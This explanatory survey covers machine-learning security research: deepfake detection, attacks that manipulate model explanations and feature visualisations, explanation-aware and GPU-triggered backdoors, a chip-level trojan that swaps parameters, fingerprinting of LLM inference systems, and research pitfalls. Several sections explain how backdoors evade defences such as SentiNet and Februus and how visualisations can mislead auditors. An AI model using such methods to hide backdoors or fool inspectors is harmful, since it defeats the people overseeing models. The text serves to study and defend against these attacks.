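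The test was hard in some respects. The faces came from StyleGAN2, a successor to the generator whose images the linear classifier detected perfectly, and an earlier research team had excluded pictures with obvious errors. Participants also had no context, such as who had published an item. But the generators date from 2022 or earlier, and the articles came from GPT-3, so people are unlikely to do better with current generators.

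### Detection outside the laboratory

Detectors still find traces in the output of current generators. *TextRich* (2026) tested them on text-containing pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector, NPR, looks for relations that upsampling creates between neighbouring pixels. It performed excellently on the original files but detected a far smaller share of the images after JPEG compression.

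Images online are routinely compressed, and people also share screenshots or photos of their screens. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that many standard tests use clean generator output and may not reflect these conditions. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) reports that diffusion images contain traces similar to those in GAN images but subtler, and that compression, blurring and resizing can weaken or remove pixel-level traces.

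New generators remain a problem as well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection* that detectors combining frequencies with image content still get notably worse on unfamiliar generators, partly because these detectors rely on obvious cues from particular ones. The researchers therefore hide some frequency bands during training to make the detector learn others. Reconstruction methods have a similar limitation. Their success on new generators can depend on the model that does the reconstructing, according to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026).

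Flawed test data can hide these weaknesses. In GenImage, a widely used collection, real and generated images differ in compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that strong compression seemed to improve one reconstruction detector. Saving all images at the same quality halved this apparent improvement. A related detector then scored 0.835 with light compression and 0.775 with strong compression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Déjà VAE* (2026), which studies autoencoder traces, found that a widely used benchmark overstates performance on images from the internet. Because a false accusation can harm someone, it reports how often each method mistakes degraded real photographs for generated images. It suggests combining such methods with detectors that are less affected by image processing.

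Newer collections, such as Chameleon and WildRF, therefore take their images from social media and art communities. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports 86 per cent accuracy on Chameleon without further training, more than 20 per cent above ten earlier methods. A social media company ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views, which amounted to millions of posts a day. It then showed fewer posts from creators who published too much generated content, unless their posts were very popular. After six weeks, views by occasional users had risen by 0.21 per cent. This figure measures engagement, not how many creators the system wrongly demoted.

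## Can explanations of a model's decisions be manipulated?

A deepfake detector or malware scanner usually returns only a score. An attribution method is meant to explain that score by calculating how much each part of the input contributed to it. Analysts can use these explanations to check an alarm, find faults in training data or look for a backdoor. These uses assume that the explanation reflects what the model did. Researchers in Berlin and Karlsruhe have shown that attackers can make this assumption false by altering either the input or the model.

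### How attribution methods work

A simple method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's value by the gradient for that feature. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the feature's weight. The table shows the results for the invented malware detector with three features, before and after the malware author adds a settings screen.

| | Weight | Contribution, original app | Contribution, altered app |
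|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reads the serial number | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Has a settings screen | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Constant | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Score | | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The contributions and the constant add up to the score, so this explanation is exact. Drebin's built-in explanations work the same way.

A neural network's gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of one input. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + x₂ but can never exceed 1, and both features are present. A small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero and gradient × input gives neither feature any credit. Integrated gradients solves this problem by moving in a straight line from a baseline x′, often all zeros, to the input x and adding up the gradients on the way:

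rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each feature therefore receives 0.5, and together they account for the whole score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it, keeping the total the same in every layer. LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It sets randomly chosen features to zero, collects the model's predictions for these variants and fits a linear model to them. The weights of this linear model serve as the explanation.

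### Which methods suit security?

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared these methods with three others. One uses plain gradients. Another, SHAP, resembles LIME but weights the variants by a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly. The third, LEMNA, was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models. The researchers, from Braunschweig and Karlsruhe, explained the decisions of four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files and one finds vulnerabilities in source code.

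They proposed six criteria. *Descriptive accuracy* measures how far the score for the predicted class falls when the k features with the highest relevance are set to zero:

DAₖ = f(x with x₁ = … = xₖ = 0)

A faster drop in the score indicates a better explanation. A *sparse* explanation assigns high relevance to only a few features, since an analyst cannot examine thousands. A *complete* method gives a meaningful explanation for every input, a *stable* one gives the same explanation every time, and an *efficient* one does not delay the analyst. A *robust* method keeps the explanation tied to the prediction even under attack. The table shows averages over the four systems.

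| Method | Remaining score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Overlap of top features between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | yes | 100% | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | yes | 100% | under 0.1 s |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | yes | 100% | under 0.1 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | no | 35% | 0.2 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | no | 29% | 180 s |
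| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | no | 28% | 4.8 s |

The last three methods depend on random variants, which makes them unstable. They also require the model to assign some variants to the opposite class. Removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so these methods could not produce a useful explanation for more than 65 per cent of the apps in the Drebin collection.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP. Analysts without access to the model's parameters can use LIME, or train a copy on the model's outputs and explain the copy. For a detector using Drebin's features, the copy and the original shared about 70 per cent of their ten most relevant features.

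The recommendation does not cover deliberate deception. The researchers judged the methods' robustness from published attacks rather than running their own, and rated all six weak.

### Altering the input

One of those attacks came from another group at TU Berlin. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, assumed a white-box attacker who can change an image slightly but cannot change the model. The attacker wants the image x′ to have a chosen explanation hₜ while the model's output g stays the same:

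minimise over x′: ‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The number γ balances the two goals. The researchers could, for example, give a photo of a dog the explanation for a photo of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, with 100 images each. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets, the changes to the images were hardly visible, and the network's classification never changed.

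The cause is the shape of the function that a network computes. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features. For the input (1.01, 1.00) it returns 1.01, and the explanation gives the first feature all the credit because only that feature has a nonzero gradient. For (1.00, 1.01) the output is the same, but the second feature gets all the credit. The function has a kink where the two features are equal, and a tiny step across it reverses the explanation. Many networks contain a great number of such kinks because they use the function max(0, z) throughout.

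Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose calculating the explanation with a smooth replacement for that function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β makes the kink rounder. With β = 1, each feature in the example receives about half the credit for both inputs. For gradient explanations, the researchers prove that the explanations of two inputs with the same output differ by at most β · C · d, where d is the distance between the inputs along the surface of equal output and C depends on the network's weights. The original network still makes the prediction, so accuracy does not drop.

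Smoothing recovered the original explanations for all six methods. When the researchers attacked the smoothed explanations directly, the manipulated explanations resembled the targets much less than without smoothing, so the defence also helps against an adaptive attacker. However, a smoothed explanation describes a smoothed version of the network, not exactly the one that made the decision.

Warnecke and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, which changes the prediction while keeping the explanation. They doubt that either kind of attack carries over easily to malware, where a change to a yes-or-no feature cannot be small and the program must still work.

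### Altering the model

Someone who supplies a model can manipulate its explanations more freely than someone who only submits an input. Suppose that the real apps that send text messages are exactly those that read the serial number. A detector with the weights 1.5 and 1.0 for these features then gives every real app the same score as one with the weights 0 and 2.5. But according to the second detector's explanations, text messages play no part in the decision. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the supplier can freely choose a model's gradients in directions that lead out of that part without changing its outputs on real data. A company could use this to hide that its model relies on sex or race.

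Methods such as LIME can be attacked in a different way, because the random variants they feed to the model look unlike real data. A manipulated model can distinguish these variants from real inputs and produce different outputs for them. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) develops further attacks on methods of this type.

### Backdoors that control the explanation

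An ordinary backdoor often gives itself away, because attribution methods tend to highlight the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), built backdoors that avoid this. Their attacker controls the training, as a company that trains models for others would, or replaces a finished model during a break-in. The attacker takes a working model and trains it further on ordinary images and images with the trigger, minimising

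(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · difference between h(x) and r

where h(x) is the model's explanation and r is the one the attacker wants. For ordinary images, r is the original model's explanation, so nothing seems to have changed. For images with the trigger, r depends on the attacker's goal.

The Karlsruhe researchers tested the attack on small colour photos, with a 4 × 4 pixel square as the trigger. They targeted three explanation methods: plain gradients, a propagation method related to LRP, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that matter most to a late layer of the network. The model was 91.9 per cent accurate before the attack and about 91 to 92 per cent accurate on ordinary images afterwards.

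| Attack | Explanation when the trigger is present | Prediction when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling | A pattern the attacker chose | Still correct for 82–89% of images |
| Red herring | A chosen pattern, or the reverse of the original explanation | The attacker's class for at least 99% |
| Full disguise | The explanation of the same image without the trigger | The attacker's class for more than 99% |

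Plain gradients were harder to control than the other two methods because they highlight scattered points, not whole regions.

Full disguise defeated two defences that search for triggers with Grad-CAM. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and tests whether it changes the classification of other images. At its usual setting, the region overlapped an ordinary trigger by 71 per cent but a disguised one by less than 1 per cent. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements identified images with an ordinary trigger almost perfectly, but was at most 65 per cent accurate for disguised triggers, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Februus, which paints over the highlighted region, reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6.3 per cent, but the disguised backdoor still succeeded in 99.9 per cent of cases.

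Full disguise would make little sense for malware, because the explanation would still list malicious features of an app that the detector classifies as harmless. In a separate experiment with a neural network using Drebin's features, the researchers therefore chose a red herring. Their trigger consisted of web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting the rest of it. The detector classified malware with this trigger as harmless, and the explanation highlighted harmless features.

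Noppel and colleagues consider comparing several explanation methods the most promising defense, since a backdoor built to deceive one method often fails to deceive another. But they also trained a model that deceived all three of their methods at once. They argue that an attacker cannot know which methods an analyst will use and that targeting every possible one would take too much computation. This protection depends on the analyst keeping the choice secret and having many methods to choose from, so it is weaker if everyone uses the same few popular tools.

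Adding noise was less useful. Noise in the images reduced ordinary accuracy long before it disabled the trigger. Averaging the explanations of 50 noisy copies weakened the attack slightly, but an adaptive attacker could restore its full effect by including the averaging in training. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses batch normalisation, a step in which many networks rescale their internal values using averages stored during training.

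### Gradient Slingshots

Attribution methods explain one decision at a time. Feature visualisation is instead meant to show what a part of a network has learned to detect. It starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step to activate a chosen feature, such as a single neuron, as strongly as possible. For a neuron that responds to spiders, the result should contain spider-like shapes.

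In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, including Konrad Rieck and Alexander Warnecke, made this procedure produce a picture of their choice. The attacker can retrain the model and knows roughly what the starting noise looks like, but does not change the network's architecture, where an inspector might notice added parts.

The attack exploits the fact that the search begins far away from any natural image. The attacker reshapes the feature's response only in the region between the starting noise and the target picture qₜ, so that the gradient at every point q leads to the target:

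gradient at q = γ · (qₜ − q)

With step size ε, each step of the search then multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about 12 per cent of the distance remains after 20 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. The proof covers only the simplest form of the search, but the attack also worked in experiments with more elaborate forms.

Retraining combines two goals:

α · (change in the network's responses to real images) + (1 − α) · (deviation from the desired gradients)

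In one experiment, the researchers replaced the visualisation of a "wolf spider" neuron with a picture of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. At α = 0.64, the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent. The new visualisation showed the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the whole picture. Giving the manipulation more weight by lowering α helped only up to a point. At α = 0.2, accuracy was down to 22 per cent and the result resembled the target less. In a test with 16 networks of different sizes, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5.

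A second experiment shows how this could mislead an auditor. The researchers trained a weapon detector on data in which all assault rifles were labelled "non-weapon". Before the attack, feature visualisation showed a rifle, and an attribution method could reveal that this feature counted towards "non-weapon". After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still missed every assault rifle, and it recognised 98.0 per cent of other weapons, down from 99.3 per cent.

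Bareeva and colleagues suggest checking which real images activate the feature most. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the spider neuron, about 72 were the same, and the only Dalmatian in the top 100 ranked first. This check needs suitable test images, and the researchers did not try it against an adaptive attacker. They cite earlier work in which retraining arbitrarily changed which real images ranked highest, so an attacker could try to manipulate both kinds of evidence.

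### Explanations as evidence

Noppel and Wressnegger recount in *SoK* that many researchers had expected explanations to help uncover adversarial examples and backdoors. Noppel and colleagues concluded from the Karlsruhe experiments that popular white-box explanation methods cannot provide faithful evidence about a model's decisions when an attacker is involved, whether a person or a program examines the explanation.

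The risk of manipulation depends largely on who controls the model. Developers who trained it themselves on data they trust mainly face manipulated inputs, and smoothing offers some protection against those. An auditor who receives a finished model from a company with something to hide is in a far weaker position, and people who can only request explanations of individual decisions are in a weaker one still. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), experiments suggest that such people would need an impractically large number of queries to detect manipulation.

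A suspicious explanation is still worth following up, because an analyst can remove the highlighted features and see whether the prediction changes. A reassuring explanation is harder to test this way, because an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that the explanation is false. When Februus painted over the highlighted regions, the disguised backdoor kept working, but most ordinary images also kept their correct class, with accuracy falling only from 91 to 84 per cent.

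It is not yet clear how far these problems extend to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace how groups of a model's internal components, called circuits, work together to produce an output. AMIRA, the project that Rieck's group will begin in 2027, will examine whether attackers can alter models or inputs so that an analyst finds a fabricated circuit. According to TU Berlin, the project also aims to detect such manipulation and make the methods more resistant to it.

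## Can hardware and mathematical libraries make a model insecure?

The same model can give different answers to the same input on two computers because processors and mathematical libraries round intermediate results differently. These rounding differences are tiny and normally harmless, but Konrad Rieck's group in Berlin has shown that attackers can exploit them. With colleagues in Bochum, the group also hid a backdoor in a chip, where nobody can find it by inspecting the stored model.

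### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store a model's values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of every operation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 separately. In the second, their sum is large enough to change the result. A detector that raises an alarm above 100 would flag this input only in the second case. With a threshold of 90, the order would make no difference, so rounding matters only for inputs very close to the decision boundary. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the order of additions can cause such misclassifications.

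Neural networks compute very long sums, which processors split into blocks. The best block size depends on the processor's memory, and BLAS, the standard for linear algebra libraries, does not prescribe the order of additions, which affects rounding. On GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large models, the matrix multiplication circuits also round differently from one generation to the next. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically produces the same results each time, but results may differ between generations. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, add 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005. The sum should be exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

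### Images on which libraries disagree

Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, searched for inputs that a model classifies differently depending on the library. They call these inputs Chimera examples. If h₁ and h₂ are the model's answers with two libraries, a Chimera example is a valid input x for which

h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)

Finding a valid input is difficult because a pixel usually has only 256 brightness levels, while the libraries' results differ by far less than one level. Rounding errors also have no gradient for an attacker to follow.

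The search therefore gives each library a different target class, for example "cat" for one and "dog" for the other, and moves the image by the average of the two gradients. Since both libraries compute almost the same function, the two goals conflict, and the image ends up near the boundary between the classes. The program rounds the image to valid brightness levels at every step and stops when the predicted class differs between the libraries.

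The researchers tested every pair of six libraries, five for ordinary processors (CPUs) and one for Nvidia GPUs. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

| Images | Two CPU libraries | One CPU library and the GPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| Large photos (ImageNet) | 27–44% | 100% |

The high rates probably come from convolution, an operation that slides small filters over an image. The CPU libraries appear to use the same code for it, while the GPU library uses its own. The clothing network has no convolutions, which would explain why the GPU library made little difference there. An established method for making ordinary adversarial examples made the CPU and GPU libraries disagree on only 1.8 per cent of the small photos.

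Chimera examples are rarely isolated points. Most lie in small pockets of inputs on which the libraries disagree. The proposed defence adds noise ζ that is larger than these pockets but too small to affect accuracy:

h(x) = class predicted for x + ζ(x, s)

The noise depends on the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same answer, but an attacker without the key cannot predict where the noise will move it. Möller and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knew everything except the key and practised with a different one. The attack never succeeded on the clothing images. On the small photos, it never succeeded between CPU and GPU libraries, but it succeeded on 0.7 per cent of the photos between CPU libraries. The noise does not remove the pockets, so someone who could submit many images to both protected systems might eventually find one on which they disagree.

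The attacker in these experiments had white-box access to the model and both libraries. Anyone with that access could make an ordinary adversarial example, which needs no second library. The advantage of a Chimera example is that it is easier to conceal. A production server would misclassify the image, while an investigator who checked it on a laptop would get the correct answer. BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big difference* also points out this risk. The attack is less reliable when a server processes several images at once, because this can change the order of additions. The researchers avoided the problem by processing one image at a time.

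### A backdoor that depends on the GPU

An attacker who supplies a model can make its predictions depend on the hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that they misclassify one chosen image on one type of GPU but classify it correctly on another. The type of GPU triggers the error, so the image needs no alteration.

The attack first moves the decision boundary towards the chosen image by minimising

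α · (gap between the two highest class scores) + β · (penalty if the original class no longer leads) + γ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for the model's altered parameters and θ₀ for the original ones. The last term keeps the changes small so that other images keep their classes. The attack then creates many slightly different versions of the model and tests them on both GPUs. Some versions only rearrange the parameters, which changes the order of additions but would not affect the result in exact arithmetic. Others flip five bits in the stored parameters.

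The researchers used three common networks and five GPU set-ups, one of which was a virtual partition of an A100. The attack succeeded in at least 94 per cent of attempts for every pair of set-ups, except that the A100 and its virtual partition computed identical results with one network. The altered models typically kept 99.8 per cent of their original performance. In a harder test, where the error had to appear on only one GPU, success rates ranged from 64 to 99 per cent. The backdoors also worked with 32-bit numbers, although higher precision can reduce differences between machines, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

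Accidental changes in how a model runs do not reliably remove backdoors. Switching to lower precision left 10 to 25 per cent of the backdoors working, and larger batches disabled only some. Further training was much more effective. After a single step on clean images, 6 per cent of the backdoors survived in one network and less than 1 per cent in the other two.

An attacker can realistically supply a manipulated model, since developers often download finished models from public platforms. The other conditions are more restrictive. The victim must use the model without further training, and the attacker must know which GPUs the victim has. The attacker must also know the image almost exactly. The backdoors tolerated only disturbances far smaller than one brightness level per pixel, so recompressing or rescaling the image would probably disable them. The attack is therefore limited to files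 that reach the model unchanged and cannot use objects in front of a camera.

### A backdoor inside the chip

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, left the model alone and altered the accelerator, the chip that runs it. The team came from Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. Their example is a car that recognises traffic signs:

1. Someone in the supply chain adds a dormant circuit, called a hardware trojan, to the accelerator's design. Chip makers don't know which models their customers will run, so the circuit has to be programmable.
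2. After the car is sold, the attacker extracts its model and calculates a backdoor for it.
3. The attacker loads the changed parameters into the circuit, for example in a workshop or through a remote update.
4. Whenever the accelerator fetches the original parameters from memory, the circuit recognises their addresses and substitutes the changed ones.

The model in the car's memory stays intact, so neither a checksum nor a search for backdoors in the stored file finds anything.

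The circuit has little room, so the attacker wants the smallest possible set of parameter changes δ:

minimise the number of nonzero entries in δ, subject to f(x; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; θ + δ) = "right of way"

Here x is a picture of a stop sign and T is the trigger. With a trigger covering 2.25 per cent of the picture, changing 13 parameters was enough in software, compared with 1,092 for an earlier method. But these changes were large. Accelerators usually store parameters as small whole numbers on a scale from the lowest value to the highest, so the few extreme values stretched the scale and altered 43,739 stored parameters. The researchers therefore also penalised the size of the changes. With this penalty, the attack needed 80 changes, or seven with a trigger covering 6.25 per cent of the picture, and left the other parameters as they were.

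They built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. With 30 changed parameters and the larger trigger, the attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and changing more parameters raised this to at most 83 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94 per cent, the same as without the backdoor. The circuit grew by 0.24 per cent and ran no slower. Warnecke and colleagues give the share of changed parameters as 0.069 per cent, but this is apparently the share of the last layer's parameters, since the whole network has millions.

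A defender could compare the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software. This can reveal a discrepancy but not the trigger. Rearranging the parameters before sending them to the chip would stop the circuit from finding the right ones, but would not expose the circuit.

This attacker needs access twice, first to the chip's design or production and later to the finished device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this feasible for states and multinational corporations. The first step has some precedent. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) recounts allegations that the US National Security Agency intercepted communication equipment in transit to install backdoors, but adds that the technical details and feasibility remain very unclear. Warnecke and colleagues tested only part of the scenario. They used a chip with reprogrammable circuits and loaded the changed parameters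 by reprogramming it. An attacker with the necessary access could add the trojan to such a chip after delivery, without needing access to the supply chain. The researchers argue that the method carries over to chips with fixed circuits, but they did not build one.

### Identifying a system from its answers

In a more modest attack that needs only chat access, Wimbauer and colleagues identified the software and hardware behind a language model from its text answers. They looked for the GPU, the inference engine that manages requests, and the attention backend, which computes how the words in a text relate to each other.

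The researchers asked the same model on three different systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38, 50 and 56 per cent, so the answer could change with the system. They also asked the model to recall a rare string of characters, find a number in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. They collected answers from 30 combinations of components and trained a classifier for each component.

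Results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. The table shows average accuracy across three small open models.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
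| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, the classifier only had to match the answers to a catalogue of known systems, and as few as 113 prompts were enough. At higher temperatures, the researchers repeated each prompt 50 times, for a total of thousands of queries, although 10 to 20 repetitions worked nearly as well. Accuracy fell to between 30 and 49 per cent when the attacker had trained at the wrong temperature.

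The tests also kept each prompt at a fixed position in its batch. In a busy service, the same request may share a batch with different requests each time, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how this alone can change the answer. Accuracy was still 68 to 99 per cent with a batch size not in the training data.

An attacker could use the result to choose a known security flaw in the engine to exploit. This is plausible for services built from open-source components, but there are only a few popular engines, so trying the known flaws of each may be easier. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run proprietary systems that an attacker cannot copy for training, so the method may not work on them. Customers could use the method to check whether a provider uses the GPU they are paying for. They would need to set the temperature to zero, because an accuracy of 58 per cent is too low to support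 an accusation.

Providers cannot realistically make all hardware and software compute in the same way. They can add noise, which makes the model somewhat less reliable, or limit the number of queries, but an attacker can evade the limit by using several accounts.

### DISTEL

Reporting the exact version of a language model does not fully specify the system a study tested, because the software and hardware running the model can also differ. The Berlin group's DISTEL project examines when such differences become a security problem. It uses differential testing, in which researchers give the same input to several systems that should behave alike and investigate every disagreement. The group's *Publications* include a 2024 paper that applied this method to programs for reading JSON, a common data format. DISTEL will also cover differences between variants of the same language model. A new doctoral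 student joined the Machine Learning and Security research group in August 2026 to work on differential testing.

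## Which research mistakes make learned security systems look better than they are?

Many learned security systems do well in published experiments but much worse in practice, even when nobody attacks them, often because the experiments were flawed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes ten of these flaws, or pitfalls, and reports at least three in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. It groups the pitfalls by the stages of building a system, from data collection to deployment.

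### Collecting and labelling data

*Sampling bias* means that the data do not represent what the system will receive in use. Real attacks are hard to collect, so researchers often combine several sources or generate artificial data. They can rarely remove the bias completely. Arp and colleagues advise them not to mix incompatible sources, to build several estimates of the real data and analyse each separately, and to state the remaining limits.

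*Label inaccuracy* means that the labels treated as correct are wrong or unstable. Malware researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, whose scanners sometimes disagree. They can check a random sample by hand, wait until the verdicts settle, or use methods that find wrong labels. Dropping doubtful cases from the test data would leave only the easy ones.

Arp and colleagues reversed 9.7 per cent of the labels in Drebin's training data, then tested one method for cleaning them. It found 84 per cent of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.2 per cent of the correct ones. They report that the wrong labels lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.73 and that cleaning restored it to 0.93, but these scores are inconsistent with the precision and recall values in the same table. Real labelling errors are probably harder to find than random ones, because they tend to affect apps that are difficult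 for scanners to classify.

Labels can also change after an experiment. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) tested software vulnerability detectors using only the labels known at each point in time. The detectors did not improve significantly over the years, although the training data kept growing.

### Training the model

*Data snooping* means training with information that would not be available in practice. Researchers may choose features by looking at the whole dataset, including the test data. They may train on newer apps than they test on, or remove apps that few scanners flag, which a real detector could not do. Researchers can avoid this by setting the test data aside early, not using them until the final evaluation, and training only on data older than the test data. They also need to use newer datasets alongside well-known ones, because they have already learned a lot about the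 old test data from earlier papers.

*Spurious correlations* are patterns that predict the label but have nothing to do with the task. If most attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, an intrusion detector may learn to recognize that part's addresses instead of the attacks. Arp and colleagues recommend using attribution methods to see what a model relies on. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what the model should learn, because a pattern that is spurious for one purpose can be useful for another.

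*Biased parameter selection* means that a system's settings depend on the test data. A developer might try 20 alarm thresholds on the test data and report the result for the best one. That threshold may work much worse on new data. Choosing it on a separate validation set solves the problem.

### Measuring performance

An *inappropriate baseline* is a missing or weak comparison, for instance when researchers compare a new neural network only with similar networks. They should also compare it with simple models and with methods that do not learn. They can also use software that automatically searches for a good standard model, and treat that model's performance as the minimum the new system has to beat.

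*Inappropriate performance measures* do not show how well a system would work in practice. If one app in 100 is malicious, a program that labels every app harmless is 99 per cent accurate but detects no malware. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing measures that reflect how a system is used day to day. For rare attacks, they favour precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks that the system detects.

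The *base rate fallacy* is a mistake in interpreting such measures, in which researchers forget how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of malware, has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and scans 100,000 apps, of which one in a thousand is malicious. It detects 95 of the 100 malicious apps but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or 8.7 per cent. In general, with a share p of malicious apps, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate a:

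precision = d·p / [d·p + a·(1 − p)]

The table shows the formula's results for the same detector, along with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the predictions agree with the true classes. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Share of malicious apps | Correct alarms | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 0.94 |
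| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 0.68 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.29 |

The ROC curve, a common chart, plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. It would look the same for all four rows, so it can make an impractical detector look excellent. For about half the alarms in the last row to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent.

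Precision looks too good when test data contain too much malware, so Arp and colleagues suggest using the Matthews correlation coefficient in such cases. But this coefficient also depends heavily on the share of malware, so it cannot replace a realistic test set. They also advise researchers to discuss how much work false alarms would cause.

### Putting the system to use

A *lab-only evaluation* tests a system under artificial conditions without discussing its practical limits. Website fingerprinting, for example, means trying to work out from encrypted traffic which sites a person visits. Many studies of it assume that people visit only sites from a fixed list, and cover only a short period. More realistic tests would account for changes in the data over time and measure running time and storage. Ideally, researchers would also deploy the system, though ethics or privacy may prevent this.

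An *inappropriate threat model* ignores attacks on the learning system itself, such as evasion and poisoning. Arp and colleagues want researchers to define what the attacker can do, and they consider it mandatory to test against adaptive attackers, with white-box access where possible. Battista Biggio, one of the pioneers of evasion attacks, explains in the commentary *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (2024) that data collected earlier cannot fully cover these attacks, so researchers have to simulate them against each new system.

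### The review of 30 papers

To see how common the pitfalls are, Arp and colleagues selected 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. The papers cover topics such as malware, network intrusion, vulnerabilities and code authorship. They include Drebin and *TESSERACT*, which members of the team had helped to write. In the conference slides, the team acknowledges pitfalls in its own work.

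Two reviewers from a pool of six assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. They considered only the paper, its appendices and any published code or data, and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. They refined the criteria twice during the review, each time reassessing the papers they had already reviewed. Before the discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

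The table's percentages come from the shortened version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024). They count only papers in which a pitfall was fully present and the authors did not acknowledge it.

| Pitfall | Fully present |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | 10% |
| Data snooping | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | 10% |
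| Inappropriate baseline | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | 17% |

The shares are higher when they include pitfalls that were only partly present or that the papers acknowledged. On this broader count, sampling bias affected 90 per cent of the papers and data snooping 73 per cent. Lab-only evaluations, inappropriate measures and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. The finding that every paper had at least three pitfalls also uses this count. The papers discussed only 22 per cent of the pitfalls the reviewers found in them.

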